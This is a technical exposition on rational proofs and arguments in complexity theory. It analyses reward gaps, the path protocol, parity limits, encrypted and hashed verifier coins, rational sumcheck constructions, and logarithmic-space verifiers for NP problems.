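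If provers may randomise, no protocol can penalise every deviation by a fixed average amount, however large the budget. Suppose a prover follows the protocol except that, once in a billion runs, it announces the output gate's count one too high. If that miscount loses $1,000, the average loss is a ten-thousandth of a cent. In general, a prover that deviates with probability ε loses at most ε times the budget on average. The weaker conditions that replaced the fixed-penalty requirement concern only wrong answers, and the 1/n²ᵈ gap satisfies them.

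### Following one path

*Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) starts from a different weakness, which arises when a prover has a queue of problems and cares about its earnings per hour rather than per problem. Under Brier's rule, a prover can earn 0.75 without counting by reporting that half of the bits equal 1. In the time an honest prover takes to count 1,000 bits for a payment of at most 1, a dishonest prover could give this answer on up to 1,000 problems and collect 750. The reward gap on each problem would have to make up for all the payments a prover misses on other problems while it does the honest work.

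Their protocol replaces the scoring rule with a spot check. Campanelli and colleagues describe it for circuits in which every gate has two inputs.

1. The prover evaluates the circuit and announces the output.
2. At the current gate, starting with the output gate, the prover sends the two input values. The verifier checks that the gate turns these two values into the value the prover has already claimed for its output. If not, it stops and pays nothing.
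3. If the gate's inputs come from other gates, the verifier flips a coin to choose one of the two, and repeats step 2 there.
4. If they are bits of the original input, the verifier looks both of them up. It pays the full reward if they match and nothing if they do not.

An honest prover always receives the full reward. Suppose the claimed output is wrong. If the check at the output gate succeeds, at least one of the two claimed input values is wrong, since two correct values would produce the correct output. The coin picks a wrong value with probability at least 1/2. If it does, the verifier moves to another gate whose claimed output is wrong. If the coin picks a wrong value every time, the verifier reaches a lowest gate where at least one of the two values disagrees with the actual input, and it catches the lie.

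On a path through d gates, the verifier flips d − 1 coins because it looks up both bits at the last gate. It therefore catches a wrong output with probability at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾, twice the simpler bound of 2⁻ᵈ. Since the reward is all or nothing, this probability is also the reward gap. For d = 20, the gap is at least about two in a million, while the scoring-rule protocol on the same two-input gates would have a gap of 4⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹².

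The worst case occurs when the prover can always make exactly one of the two input values wrong. A parity gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, always allows this. An "and" gate prevents it when both inputs are really 0 and the prover has claimed an output of 1. The prover must then lie about both inputs, so the verifier's coin is certain to select a false value.

The same reasoning works for gates with more inputs. In the earlier circuit of depth 3 with 1,000-input gates, the verifier would choose twice among 1,000 wires and catch a wrong output with probability at least 10⁻⁶. This gap is a trillion times as large as the scoring rule's. But the prover would have to send 1,000 values for each gate on the path, and the verifier would have to read them all and then look up every bit of the input. Under the scoring rule, the verifier avoids this work by asking for a count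 and testing a single bit. With two-input gates, the verifier in the path protocol does only a constant amount of checking per gate, and for a depth of c × log₂ n the gap is at least n⁻ᶜ, which is noticeable.

Checking a single path works poorly for deep circuits, because 2⁻ᵈ becomes tiny even if the circuit is fairly small. A one-message protocol in Azar's thesis suits them better. The prover writes down the value of every gate, and the verifier picks one gate at random and checks its value against the values of its inputs. If the output is wrong, at least one gate's value must be inconsistent with its inputs, so the gap is at least one over the number of gates, whatever the depth. The prover's message is as long as the circuit, though the verifier reads only a few bits of it. For a full tree of depth 20, the prover sends about two million bits, including the inputs, compared with 41 bits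 for a single path.

### Lazy provers on a parity tree

Campanelli and Gennaro say their protocol removes the incentive to give quick wrong answers on some bounded-depth circuits. This depends heavily on the choice of circuit, as a full tree of parity gates shows.

A prover can begin by guessing the output. It then evaluates the left half of the tree honestly and claims whatever value for the right half makes the output gate consistent. If the verifier's coin toss selects the left half, the prover already knows every value it will need. If the toss selects the right half, the prover repeats the procedure there, with the claimed value as its guess. This takes two thirds of the honest work on average, because the prover always evaluates half of the tree and, half of the time, repeats the procedure on a tree half the size. The verifier catches the prover only if the guess was wrong and every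 toss selects the right half, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵈ.

At depth 20, the prover saves a third of the work and gives up about a millionth of the payment. If the honest evaluation costs a dollar, the verifier would need a budget of about $350,000 to make this shortcut unprofitable. A prover that makes up every value instead of evaluating anything does much worse. Its claimed value for the lowest gate is right only half the time, so it earns half the reward, while a prover that does no work earns 0.75 under Brier's rule.

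### Buying a larger gap with more paths

The verifier can follow r independent paths and pay the full reward only if all of them are consistent. Where one path catches a wrong output with probability a, r paths catch it with probability

1 − (1 − a)ʳ,

which is close to r × a as long as that number is small. The all-or-nothing condition is essential. If the verifier paid a share of the reward for each consistent path, a lie would lose the same fraction of the total as before.

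Checking more paths widens the gap much more than adding tests did in the counting protocols, where the gap could grow at most with the square root of the number of tests because honest and dishonest reports both produced passes and fails. In the path protocol an honest prover never fails, so a single inconsistency shows that the prover is dishonest. More paths also reduce the work a lazy prover can skip on the parity tree, since each new path may force it to evaluate another part.

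The verifier still has to do a lot of work. At depth 20 with a = 2⁻¹⁹, a gap of 1% takes about 5,300 paths, or 105,000 gate checks, which is a tenth of the work of evaluating a full tree. A gap of 50% takes about 363,000 paths and over seven million gate checks. The tree has only about a million gates, so evaluating it directly would take the verifier far less work.

In an appendix, Campanelli and colleagues work out when a verifier can enlarge the gap by repetition while keeping the number of runs well below the input length. They put the gap of one run at 1/T, where T is the size of the computation, so a gap of ε takes roughly ε × T runs. A constant gap would need a number of runs proportional to T, which is no saving. They therefore aim for a gap that shrinks slowly as T grows, one over the s-th root of T for some constant s, which takes about T⁽¹⁻¹ᐟˢ⁾ runs. If T = nᶜ, the number of runs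 grows more slowly than the input length n whenever c is less than s/(s − 1). For s = 3, the computation has to be smaller than n¹·⁵.

The paper's numerical example has T = 2²⁰ and s = 3, with a stated gap of about 5%. The cube root of 2²⁰ is about 102, so the gap is actually just under 1%, and reaching it takes about 10,300 runs. A gap of 5% would take about 54,000 runs. The saving over reading the whole input depends on the input's length. If the input has 65,536 bits and each run reads two of them, 10,300 runs make about 20,600 lookups, equal to nearly a third of the input length. If the input has only 10,300 bits, there are as many runs as bits, and the verifier might as well read the whole input.

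### What parity rules out

For some functions, no protocol can reach a large gap if the verifier reads only a few input bits. The parity of a string of n bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so flipping any single bit changes the answer. Campanelli and colleagues use this to show that an ordinary interactive proof of parity cannot work if the verifier skips part of the input, because a verifier that accepts a true claim about one string will usually also accept the same claim about a string that differs only in a bit it did not read. The same comparison gives a numerical limit on the reward gap of a rational proof.

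Let the verifier read at most q of the n bits, and let payments lie between 0 and 1. Write h(x) for the average payment of an honest prover on input x. Let x′ be the string x with bit i flipped, and suppose that a prover facing x behaves exactly as an honest prover would on x′. It reports the wrong parity. The verifier notices a difference only if it reads bit i, so the prover earns at least h(x′) minus the probability that the verifier reads bit i in an honest run on x′. The reward gap Δ cannot exceed what this particular liar loses:

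Δ ≤ h(x) − h(x′) + (probability that the verifier reads bit i in an honest run on x′).

Now average this inequality over all strings x and all positions i. Every string appears equally often as x and as x′, so the honest payments cancel. The verifier reads at most q of n positions, so the last term averages at most q/n. Therefore

Δ ≤ q/n.

The bound holds for any number of rounds, any payment rule and any amount of computation by the verifier, because it depends only on how many input bits the verifier reads. It holds even if the prover's messages influence which bits those are. A gap of 1% on parity requires reading at least 1% of the input, and a gap of one half requires reading at least half. A logarithmic-time verifier reads only O(log n) bits, so its gap on parity must shrink almost as fast as 1/n.

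The path protocol reaches this limit exactly. A tree of parity gates with depth d has n = 2ᵈ input bits, the verifier reads two of them, and the gap is 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ = 2/n. The bit-counting protocol also determines parity, since the count of ones is either odd or even. Its verifier reads one bit, and its gap is 1/n², whereas the limit for one bit is 1/n. For 1,024 bits, the gap is about 0.2% with the path protocol, which needs ten rounds, and about 0.0001% with the bit-counting protocol, which needs one message.

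Parity is the extreme case because flipping any bit of any input changes the answer. A contrasting case is the question of whether a string contains a 1. The prover can answer "no" and receive 0.5 without any check, or answer "yes" and point to a position. The verifier then reads that position and pays 1 if it finds a 1 and nothing otherwise. If the string contains a 1, an honest prover earns 1 and a dishonest one earns 0.5. If it does not, an honest prover earns 0.5 and a dishonest one earns nothing. The gap is 0.5 for strings of any length, and the verifier reads at most one bit. Flipping any bit of an all-zero string also changes the answer, but when a string has a single 1, only that bit matters and the prover can point the verifier to it.

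A prover that can predict which bits the verifier will leave unread can also exploit them. Campanelli and Datta tried to remove the interaction from both circuit protocols by deriving the verifier's random choices from a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the conversation so far. A verifier that has not read the whole input cannot include it in the hash. A prover can therefore take an honest proof for one string and present it for another that differs only in positions the verifier never looks up. The verifier makes the same choices and gives the same reward, even if the correct answer has changed. Adding a hash of the entire input blocks this attack, but Campanelli and Datta found others that earn nearly the full honest reward for a false claim. The reward gaps in both protocols depend on the verifier choosing where to look only after the prover has committed itself.

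## Why cryptographic protocols need a noticeable gap

The path protocol works because the prover commits to two values at each gate before it learns which one the verifier will follow. The protocol takes one exchange of messages per layer, so both sides have to stay online. In 2014, Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald compressed such protocols into a single exchange. The verifier flips all its coins in advance and sends the results encrypted, and the prover sends all its replies at once. A prover that can break the encryption learns which values the verifier will check, so the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, which makes the protocol a rational argument.

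### What a bounded prover may gain

A prover with limited power can still try to guess the decryption key. It will almost certainly fail, but if it plays honestly after a wrong guess, the attempt costs it no reward, and a right guess may earn it more than an honest prover gets. Azar and Micali's strict inequality is therefore too much to ask. The definition by Guo's group replaces it with two conditions on every prover of limited power:

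- Its average payment exceeds the honest prover's by at most a negligible amount.
- If it leads the verifier to a wrong answer with noticeable probability, its average payment falls short of the honest prover's by a noticeable amount.

With only the limit on gains, a prover could skip the computation, always send the same default answer and lose almost nothing. Guo's group added the required loss to rule this out. Campanelli and Datta measure the loss as a share of the honest payment and let the prover pick the function, the input and the false claim. They prove that a protocol meets their condition exactly when its reward gap is noticeable.

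### Hiding the verifier's coins

The conversion starts from an interactive rational proof with several rounds and a gap of Δ.

1. The verifier flips the coins for all rounds. For each round it encrypts the coins up to that point under a fresh key, and it sends all the ciphertexts together.
2. The prover works out its reply for each round without decrypting anything. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, makes this possible. If there are only polynomially many coin sequences, a simpler tool is enough: the prover lists its reply to every sequence, and the verifier retrieves one entry without revealing which.
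3. The prover sends its answer and the encrypted replies.
4. The verifier decrypts the replies and pays what the interactive protocol would have paid.

To see what a liar can earn, imagine that someone replaces the encrypted coins for all rounds after the third with encryptions of unrelated coins. The prover's replies for the first three rounds must stay almost the same. If they changed detectably, anyone could use this prover to tell the two sets of ciphertexts apart, because reading the first three replies takes only the first three keys. The early replies therefore hardly depend on the later coins, as if the prover had not received those coins yet. An interactive prover can imitate this behaviour round by round and earn the same average payment, up to some small ε. In the interactive protocol, a prover that is wrong with probability μ loses at least μ × Δ, so in the encrypted version it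 loses at least

μ × Δ − ε.

Suppose ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. With a gap of 10⁻³, a prover that always lies loses at least 0.000999999999, so the encryption makes practically no difference. The guarantee fails only for provers that lie less than about once in a billion runs, which is why the definition requires a loss only for provers with a noticeable error probability. With a gap of 4⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, the possible gain is about a million times the gap, and the formula no longer guarantees that a lying prover loses anything.

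Such a small gap can fail in practice as well as in theory. Suppose the verifier pays by Brier's rule, half of the bits equal 1, and the prover has time to try one in 2³⁸ of all possible keys. If it finds the key, it learns which bit the verifier will test, reports that all bits have the same value as that one, and earns 1 instead of the honest average of 0.75. If it doesn't find the key, it tells the lie that lowers its expected payment least. The key search adds 0.25 × 2⁻³⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁰ to its average payment. With a gap of 4⁻³⁰, this prover always lies and earns more on average than an honest one.

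A longer key would make ε smaller, but a prover can guess a k-bit key with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so pushing the gain below 4⁻ⁿ takes a key of roughly 2n bits. That length may be acceptable for a verifier that reads its whole input anyway, but a verifier that must run in polylogarithmic time (bounded by a power of log n) could not read the key. A noticeable gap avoids this problem because it exceeds every negligible ε once inputs are long enough.

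### The last step of an ordinary proof

The 2014 construction covers circuits of logarithmic depth. Its gap shrinks with depth, as the path protocol's does, and stops being noticeable for deeper circuits. For 1,024 input bits and a depth of 100 (the square of log₂ 1,024), the path protocol's guaranteed gap is only about 10⁻³⁰.

In 2016, the same four researchers took a different approach and paid for only one step of an ordinary interactive proof. They started from a 2008 proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in which the verifier catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2, however deep the circuit is.

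The verifier questions the prover about each layer in turn, which takes little time overall. The slow step comes at the end, when the verifier must read every bit of the input to evaluate a polynomial that encodes it.

In a small example with two input bits, w₀ and w₁, the polynomial is the straight line with value w₀ at 0 and w₁ at 1. Its value at z is w₀(1 − z) + w₁z. Modulo 7, where only remainders after division by 7 are kept, the value at z = 5 is 3w₀ + 5w₁, so changing either bit changes the value. The real protocol uses polynomials in several variables over larger finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). The value is then a long sum, but each term still depends on one input bit.

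In ordinary proofs, the sumcheck protocol reduces a long sum to the value of a single term at a random point. This works only if the terms come from a low-degree polynomial, and raw input bits generally do not. The rational sumcheck of 2016 does not need this structure because it uses a scoring rule to set the payment for the sum.

### Turning a finite-field sum into a payment

Suppose first that the terms are n ordinary whole numbers between 0 and M − 1. The prover reports their sum. The verifier picks a random term x and flips a coin that lands heads with probability x/M. The overall probability of heads is the true sum divided by nM. The reported sum therefore gives a forecast of heads, and the verifier pays the prover for it by Brier's rule. An error of one in the sum changes the forecast by 1/(nM), so the gap is 1/(nM)².

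This does not work directly in a finite field, because taking remainders discards information. Sums of 1 and 8, for example, are equal modulo 7 but correspond to different forecasts. The verifier therefore asks for both the full sum and its remainder. It pays nothing if the two are inconsistent, and otherwise bases the payment on the full sum. To be paid, a prover that misstates the remainder must also misstate the full sum.

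In the example, suppose both bits are 1. The terms are then 3 and 5, the full sum is 8 and the remainder is 1. With n = 2 and M = 7, the verifier reads one bit and gets heads with probability 8/14. To falsely claim a remainder of 2, the prover must report a full sum of 9, which costs it (1/14)², or about 0.5% of the budget.

In a larger field with pᵐ elements, where p is prime, each element behaves like a list of m remainders modulo p. The prover reports m full sums, and the verifier pays for one of them, chosen at random. Since a liar may falsify just one of the m sums, the gap falls to 1/(m(np)²). For 1,024 input bits and a field with 2²⁰ elements, the gap is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is small but noticeable. It does not depend on the depth of the circuit.

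### Why the combination keeps its gap

In the combined protocol, the verifier runs the ordinary proof and gets the last value through the rational sumcheck. It pays the sumcheck's reward if the ordinary checks pass and nothing if they fail.

Let s be the largest probability with which the ordinary proof accepts a false claim when the last value is correct. A prover that has claimed a false output can end up in three situations:

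- The checks pass and the last value is correct. The prover earns what an honest one would, but this happens with probability at most s.
- The checks pass and the last value is wrong. The prover loses at least Δ in the sumcheck.
- The checks fail. The prover loses the whole honest payment, which is at least Δ.

On average it therefore loses at least (1 − s) × Δ. With s = 1/2, the gap halves, to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in the example, and putting one cent at risk takes a budget of about $1.7 million. This comparison holds only if the prover cannot influence the point at which the verifier evaluates the polynomial. Otherwise the prover could steer towards points where even honest answers earn more.

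The nested protocols of the last section divided the gap by n² for every layer. Here the prover faces a scoring rule only once, so the gap is divided by n² only once. With encryption added, the 2016 construction gives a single-exchange rational argument for every polynomial-time computation. That version needs many evaluations of the polynomial and pays the prover the average of the rewards, which divides the gap by the number of evaluations.

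Campanelli and colleagues apply the same composition to modern cryptographic proofs, aiming to make rational arguments fast enough to run. Their prover commits cryptographically to the intermediate values of the computation and uses the path protocol for the polynomials that encode public data. A polynomial with 1,024 coefficients becomes a circuit about 15 layers deep, with ten layers of additions above a few layers of multiplications, so the guaranteed gap for one evaluation is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 5,000 times the gap of the rational sumcheck for the same number of bits, but the protocol needs a round of messages per layer. Other polynomials encode the computation itself, and their gap is much smaller for large computations. When there are several evaluations, the verifier pays the smallest of the rewards instead of the average, so a prover caught in one lie loses the whole reward,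 while honest provers still receive the full amount.

In the commitment-based construction, if the cryptography fails with probability ε₂ and the underlying proof with probability ε₁, the remaining gap is Δ × (1 − ε₁ − ε₂). A failure lets a liar collect at most the honest payment, so even a tiny gap stays positive. This construction needs a noticeable gap because of the prover's effort, not the encryption. Encrypted coins don't protect a tiny gap in general. Even if the probabilities in two situations differ by at most 2⁻⁴⁰, an event with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ in one can have probability zero in the other, and being caught may be such an event.

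### Short proofs for NP

For NP problems, a large gap is easy to get if the prover can send a long message. The verifier can use the payment rule for finding a 1 in a string, with a certificate in place of the position. The gap is again 0.5 for formulas of any size, but the certificate for a formula with a million variables is a million bits long.

The prover's message can also be short if the gap is allowed to be tiny. Guo's group found a protocol for every NP problem in which the prover sends only one bit. For a formula with n variables, a simple rule of this kind pays 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ for "no", and for "yes" it pays 1 if a random assignment satisfies the formula. On average, "yes" earns nothing if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2⁻ⁿ, twice the reward for "no", if it is satisfiable. The gap is 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred variables.

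No protocol is likely to combine short messages with a noticeable gap. The version of the theorem by Campanelli and colleagues covers rational proofs with public verifier coins, messages of logarithmic total length, and a polynomial-time verifier. If such a protocol has a noticeable gap, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem without a prover.

Logarithmically many bits allow only polynomially many conversations, so the algorithm goes through all of them, runs the payment rule many times on each, and estimates the average payment to within Δ/3. The best strategy for the correct answer earns at least Δ more on average than the best strategy for the wrong one, so estimates this accurate identify the correct answer. With 1,000 possible conversations and a gap of 0.01, about 400,000 runs per conversation are enough to be right at least two thirds of the time. With a gap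 of 4⁻³⁰, the algorithm would need about 5 × 10³⁷ runs per conversation, which is why the theorem does not cover protocols with tiny gaps.

The proof as written compares the best single conversation ending in "yes" with the best one ending in "no". This works if only the prover speaks. With several rounds, a dishonest prover in the path protocol can collect the full reward by luck, so the best "yes" and "no" conversations can earn the same reward. The algorithm should instead work backwards from the last message, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and choosing the prover's best reply at each step. Neither operation increases the estimation errors, so the theorem still holds.

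Guo's group had proved the result in 2014 for a single message of logarithmic length. In 2017, Campanelli and Gennaro extended it to polylogarithmically many rounds and bits, but they assumed that NP problems have no randomised algorithms even in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly above polynomial time. The newer theorem covers only logarithmic communication, but it requires the weaker assumption that NP problems have no randomised polynomial-time algorithms.

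### Paying for knowledge

Rational arguments avoid this obstacle because they only have to make lying unprofitable for provers with limited computing power. A dishonest conversation may still earn the highest reward if no such prover could find it. The algorithm above considers every possible conversation, so the best-paid one may not give the correct answer.

Campanelli and colleagues use this freedom to define a rational argument of knowledge, which rewards a prover for having a certificate and not just for claiming that one exists. The distinction matters when everyone knows a certificate exists, as with the secret key behind a public one. The definition uses an extractor, an efficient procedure that interacts with the prover to try to obtain the certificate. If the extractor fails with noticeable probability, the prover must earn noticeably less than an honest prover that has a certificate.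 Nothing similar is possible for false statements, since nobody has a certificate for them and a prover may as well run the protocol for whatever reward it pays.

One suggested use is a prize for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Whether such a prize makes sense depends on the reward gap. With a prize of $1 million and a gap of 1%, the guarantee still allows somebody with no proof to collect $990,000 on average. Running the protocol would have to cost more than $990,000 to deter such people. Honest participants would bear the same cost, which leaves less than $10,000 to pay them for finding the proof. In general, a prize of B with a reward gap of Δ can pay for a search costing at most B × Δ if it must also deter people without a proof. Campanelli and colleagues leave this deterrence outside their definition and suggest making the protocol artificially expensive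 to run.

### Coins from a hash

Ideally, a smart contract that pays for computations would pay after receiving a single message. The usual way to remove interaction is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which derives the verifier's coins from a hash of the conversation, as in the attempt on the circuit protocols. Even if the hash covers the whole input, the prover can compute the coins in private and retry until it gets favorable ones.

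Campanelli and Datta demonstrate this on the bit-counting protocol. In their example, 50 of 100 bits equal 1. When asked whether at least 51 bits equal 1, a dishonest prover announces 51 ones and computes the hash to see which bit the verifier would test. If that bit is 1, the prover submits the claim. If not, it tries the same thing with the question for 52, and so on up to 100. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so all fifty fail with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. A dishonest prover that succeeds at the first attempt earns 0.76, while an honest prover averages 0.75.

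This attack also works when the client fixes the question, as it normally would, instead of letting the prover choose it. If the question is whether at least 51 bits equal 1, the prover can announce any count from 51 to 100, and each count produces a new hash.

The path protocol has the same weakness. Campanelli and Datta's prover claims that a tree of "and" gates outputs 1, although the left half of the input consists of zeros. It says that every value is 1 and escapes detection if the first coin leads to the right half. To get a fresh coin, it changes one gate at the bottom left into an "or" gate, which leaves the output unchanged. On a tree of parity gates, the prover has enough choice even if the function is fixed, because it can choose which of the two inputs to misstate at every gate. It fails only if both choices lead to the false value and every continuation fails too. If F(d) is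 the probability of failure at depth d, then F(1) = 1 and F(d) = (F(d − 1)/2)², so the gap collapses as the depth grows.

| Depth of parity tree | Gap with a live verifier | Gap with hashed coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/16,384 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Campanelli and Datta compare only rewards, so in their model attempts are free. Suppose instead that each attempt costs h, that honest work costs c, and that a live verifier would catch the lie with probability Δ and then pay nothing. If fresh attempts never run out, the liar needs 1/(1 − Δ) of them on average and then collects the full budget, just as an honest prover does. Honest work is cheaper only if

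Δ > 1 − h/c.

The condition no longer depends on the budget, so paying more does not help. If honest work costs five cents and an attempt costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, the gap has to exceed 0.99998. A noticeable gap is far from enough, and a protocol that meets this condition catches nearly every lie, much like an ordinary proof. The alternative is to raise h. Campanelli and colleagues mention a transform by Fischlin that forces the prover to compute many hashes per attempt, but leave open whether it is secure for rational arguments.

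### A verifier that wants to pay less

Hashing would also have stopped the verifier from choosing the random coins, which it can exploit to save money. Under Brier's rule, an honest report that 75% of the bits equal 1 earns 0.9375 if the tested bit is 1 and 0.4375 if it is 0, so a verifier that wants to pay less will look for a 0. A prover that expects this does best to report 50%, which earns 0.75 either way, so the report no longer contains any information about the input.

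The path protocol is less exposed because an honest prover passes on every path and the verifier can save money only by refusing to pay. Campanelli and Datta know of only one study of rational verifiers, by Inasawa and Yasunaga in 2017. It applies only to specific threshold circuits.

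## What a constant gap buys with a logarithmic-space verifier

The verifiers in the shallow-circuit protocols save time by reading only a few bits of the input, and reading so few bits is enough to force a small gap on problems such as parity. Chen and colleagues also study verifiers that save memory instead of time. Such a verifier reads the whole input and one polynomial-length message from the prover, but it has only O(log n) bits of working memory and flips O(log n) coins. For an input of a million bits, it can store a few counters and positions of about 20 bits each. Under these limits, every NP problem has a protocol with a constant reward gap, which does not shrink as inputs grow.

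### Checking a certificate without storing it

A certificate for a satisfiable formula gives a value for every variable, which is more than the verifier can store. The prover could repeat each value wherever the variable occurs, but it could then make the same variable true in one place and false in another. In *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems*, Condon outlines a remedy due to Lipton, which reduces the consistency check to whether two lists contain the same entries and compares a short fingerprint of each.

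One way to do this applies to a formula made of clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true.

1. The prover goes through the formula clause by clause and lists every occurrence of a variable with its claimed value. The verifier reads along and checks that the values make every clause true.
2. The prover lists the same entries again, sorted by variable. The verifier checks that all entries for a variable have the same value.
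3. The verifier checks that the two lists contain the same entries.

For the last step, the verifier treats each entry as a number a, picks a secret random number r, and, for each list, multiplies the differences r − a modulo a prime. Lists with the same entries give the same product, whatever order the entries are in. Two lists of equal length with different entries give different polynomials in r, which agree at fewer values of r than each list has entries.

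With 1,000 variables and 1,000 clauses, each list has 3,000 entries, and a prime just above two million is large enough to give every possible entry its own number. The verifier uses twenty coin flips to pick r from about a million values, so different lists pass with probability below 0.3%. The prover's message is about 126,000 bits, while the verifier stores r, two running products of 21 bits each, the latest entry and a few counters.

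The verifier has to pick r before it starts reading, because it cannot go back over the message. It also has to keep r secret, as in any check of this kind, because a prover that knew r could look for two different lists with the same fingerprint. Condon reports that verifiers with logarithmic memory can handle only problems in P if the prover sees their coin flips.

### A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no"

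Chen and colleagues combine such a check with the payment rule for finding a 1 in a string. The prover receives 1/2 for answering "no". For answering "yes", it receives 1 if the check accepts the accompanying proof and 0 if not.

On a satisfiable formula, an honest "yes" earns 1 and a false "no" earns 1/2, so lying loses 1/2. On an unsatisfiable formula, an honest "no" earns 1/2, while a false "yes" earns, on average, the probability that the check accepts a bad proof. That probability is usually capped at 1/3, so lying loses at least 1/6. The gap is thus at least 1/6 for formulas of any size, and with a budget of six cents, a dishonest prover expects to lose at least one cent.

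The verifier can widen the gap by balancing the prover's two possible losses. If a bad proof passes with probability at most s and the verifier pays a for "no", the prover loses 1 − a by falsely answering "no" and at least a − s by falsely answering "yes". The smaller of these two values is largest at a = (1 + s)/2, where both equal (1 − s)/2. With s = 1/3, the verifier should pay 2/3 for "no", which doubles the gap to 1/3. With the fingerprint check, s is below 0.003, so paying 1/2 already gives a gap of almost 1/2.

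A gap above 1/2 is probably impossible for satisfiability with this kind of verifier. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so such a gap would put the average reward above 1/2 for every honest answer and below 1/2 for every wrong one. Any message with the answer "no" and an average reward above 1/2 would then certify that the formula is unsatisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm could check this certificate by trying every sequence of coin flips, since O(log n) coins allow only polynomially many. Unsatisfiability would therefore be in NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

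Even a gap of 1/2 is a weak incentive to search when "yes" is rare. If one formula in a hundred is satisfiable, a prover that searches earns on average at most 1/200 of the budget more than one that always says "no". If each search costs $1, the budget has to exceed $200 for searching to pay off. A prover that searches but misses an existing satisfying assignment will also say "no" in good faith, and no payment rule can prevent this error.

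### Averaging over several questions

Some problems need answers to several NP questions. Suppose the verifier has a list of who knows whom among 1,024 people and must estimate, to within a factor of two, the size of the largest clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else. Whether a clique of at least k people exists is an NP question, with the clique as the certificate. The verifier can ask this for k = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, ten questions in all.

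In the general protocol of Chen and colleagues, the prover sends a final answer, an answer to each of γ questions, and a proof for every "yes". The verifier pays the average of the γ rewards if the final answer follows from the individual ones, and otherwise fines the prover 1. (Paying nothing would be enough, since an honest prover earns at least 1/2, and it keeps payments between 0 and 1.)

To mislead the verifier, a prover has to lie about at least one question. It loses at least 1/6 on that question, or at least 1/(6γ) averaged over all γ questions. For γ = 10, the gap is 1/60, or about 1.7%, so a budget of 60 cents puts one cent at risk. One lie can be enough to mislead the verifier. If the largest clique has 20 people, a false "yes" for k = 32 changes the answer from "16 to 31" to "32 to 63". Finding the exact size this way takes 1,023 questions, one for each k from 2 to 1,024. This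 reduces the gap to 1/6,138 and raises the budget needed to put one cent at risk to $61.38.

The verifier can reuse the same coin flips for all the extra questions, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent.

The loss shrinks only in proportion to γ because the verifier fixes all questions before it reads any answers. If the first answer determined the second question, a lie could increase the prover's total reward, as with the nested counting questions. The lie might lose the prover only 1/6 on the first question, but would gain it 1/2 on the second by steering the verifier from a question whose true answer is "no" to one whose true answer is "yes".

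Chang and Squire, in *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits*, call questions parallel if the algorithm asks them all at once and serial if later ones may depend on earlier replies. An algorithm with k serial questions can ask at most 2ᵏ − 1 different ones across all possible replies, so it can ask all of these in parallel instead. A binary search for the exact clique size takes ten serial questions, which become the 1,023 parallel questions above. Each additional serial question therefore roughly halves the gap in this protocol. Chang and Squire note that some yes/no problems need the full parallel list unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

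The verifier cannot avoid dividing by γ by paying only the smallest reward, the method Campanelli and colleagues use for polynomial evaluations. An honest "no" earns only 1/2, so a single one would set the whole payment to 1/2, and the prover would then lose nothing by falsely answering "no" to another question.

A different rule does improve the constant. For the ten clique questions, the verifier can ask for a single clique and pay (i + 1)/11 for a group of at least 2ⁱ people that passes the check, with i from 0 to 10. A prover that understates the size by one step loses 1/11. A prover that overstates the size has no valid clique to show and earns at most 0.003, while an honest prover earns at least 1/11. The gap is therefore about 9% instead of 1.7%. With only two steps, this is again the rule for NP, which pays 1/2 for no certificate and 1 for a valid one.

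### From a gap back to questions

Chen and colleagues study one-message protocols whose verifier has logarithmic memory and randomness. They prove that such protocols with gap parameter γ can answer exactly the yes/no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with O(γ) parallel queries to an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. The gap and the number of queries therefore determine each other up to constant factors. This holds whether γ is constant or grows with the input size, up to a polynomial.

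The averaging protocol proves one direction, except that the verifier may not have enough memory to work out a polynomial-time algorithm's questions. Buss and Hay (1987), in *On Truth-Table Reducibility to SAT and the Difference Hierarchy over NP*, showed that algorithms with logarithmic memory can solve the same problems as polynomial-time algorithms when both can consult a satisfiability oracle in parallel. Chen and colleagues use Wagner's version of this result, which also preserves the number of questions.

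For the other direction, take any protocol of this kind with gap parameter γ. The algorithm cuts the range from 0 to 1 into 2γ intervals of length 1/(2γ) and asks two questions about each:

- Is there a message whose average payment falls in this interval?
- Is there such a message that answers "yes"?

Both questions are in NP. The message is the certificate, and an algorithm can compute its average payment by going through the polynomially many sequences of coin flips.

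From the 4γ replies, the algorithm finds the highest interval that contains any message, which must include the best honest message. Any other message in that interval earns at most 1/(2γ) less than the best one, but a message with a wrong answer would earn more than 1/γ less, so every message in the interval gives the correct answer. The algorithm answers "yes" if the oracle found a "yes" message there, and "no" otherwise.

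For the NP protocol with γ = 6, there are twelve intervals and 24 questions. If the formula is satisfiable, the top interval contains a "yes" message. If not, the highest occupied interval starts at 1/2 and contains only "no" messages. The algorithm asks 24 questions to solve a problem that needs only one, and using all 24 in the averaging protocol would give a gap of only 1/144. The theorem gives the exact scaling of the gap with the number of questions, but not the exact gap of any particular protocol.

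### Larger gaps, fewer problems

Under the theorem, a verifier that requires a gap of Δ can only get answers to problems that an algorithm can solve with about 4/Δ parallel NP questions. This restricts the verifier only if algorithms can solve more problems by asking more questions.

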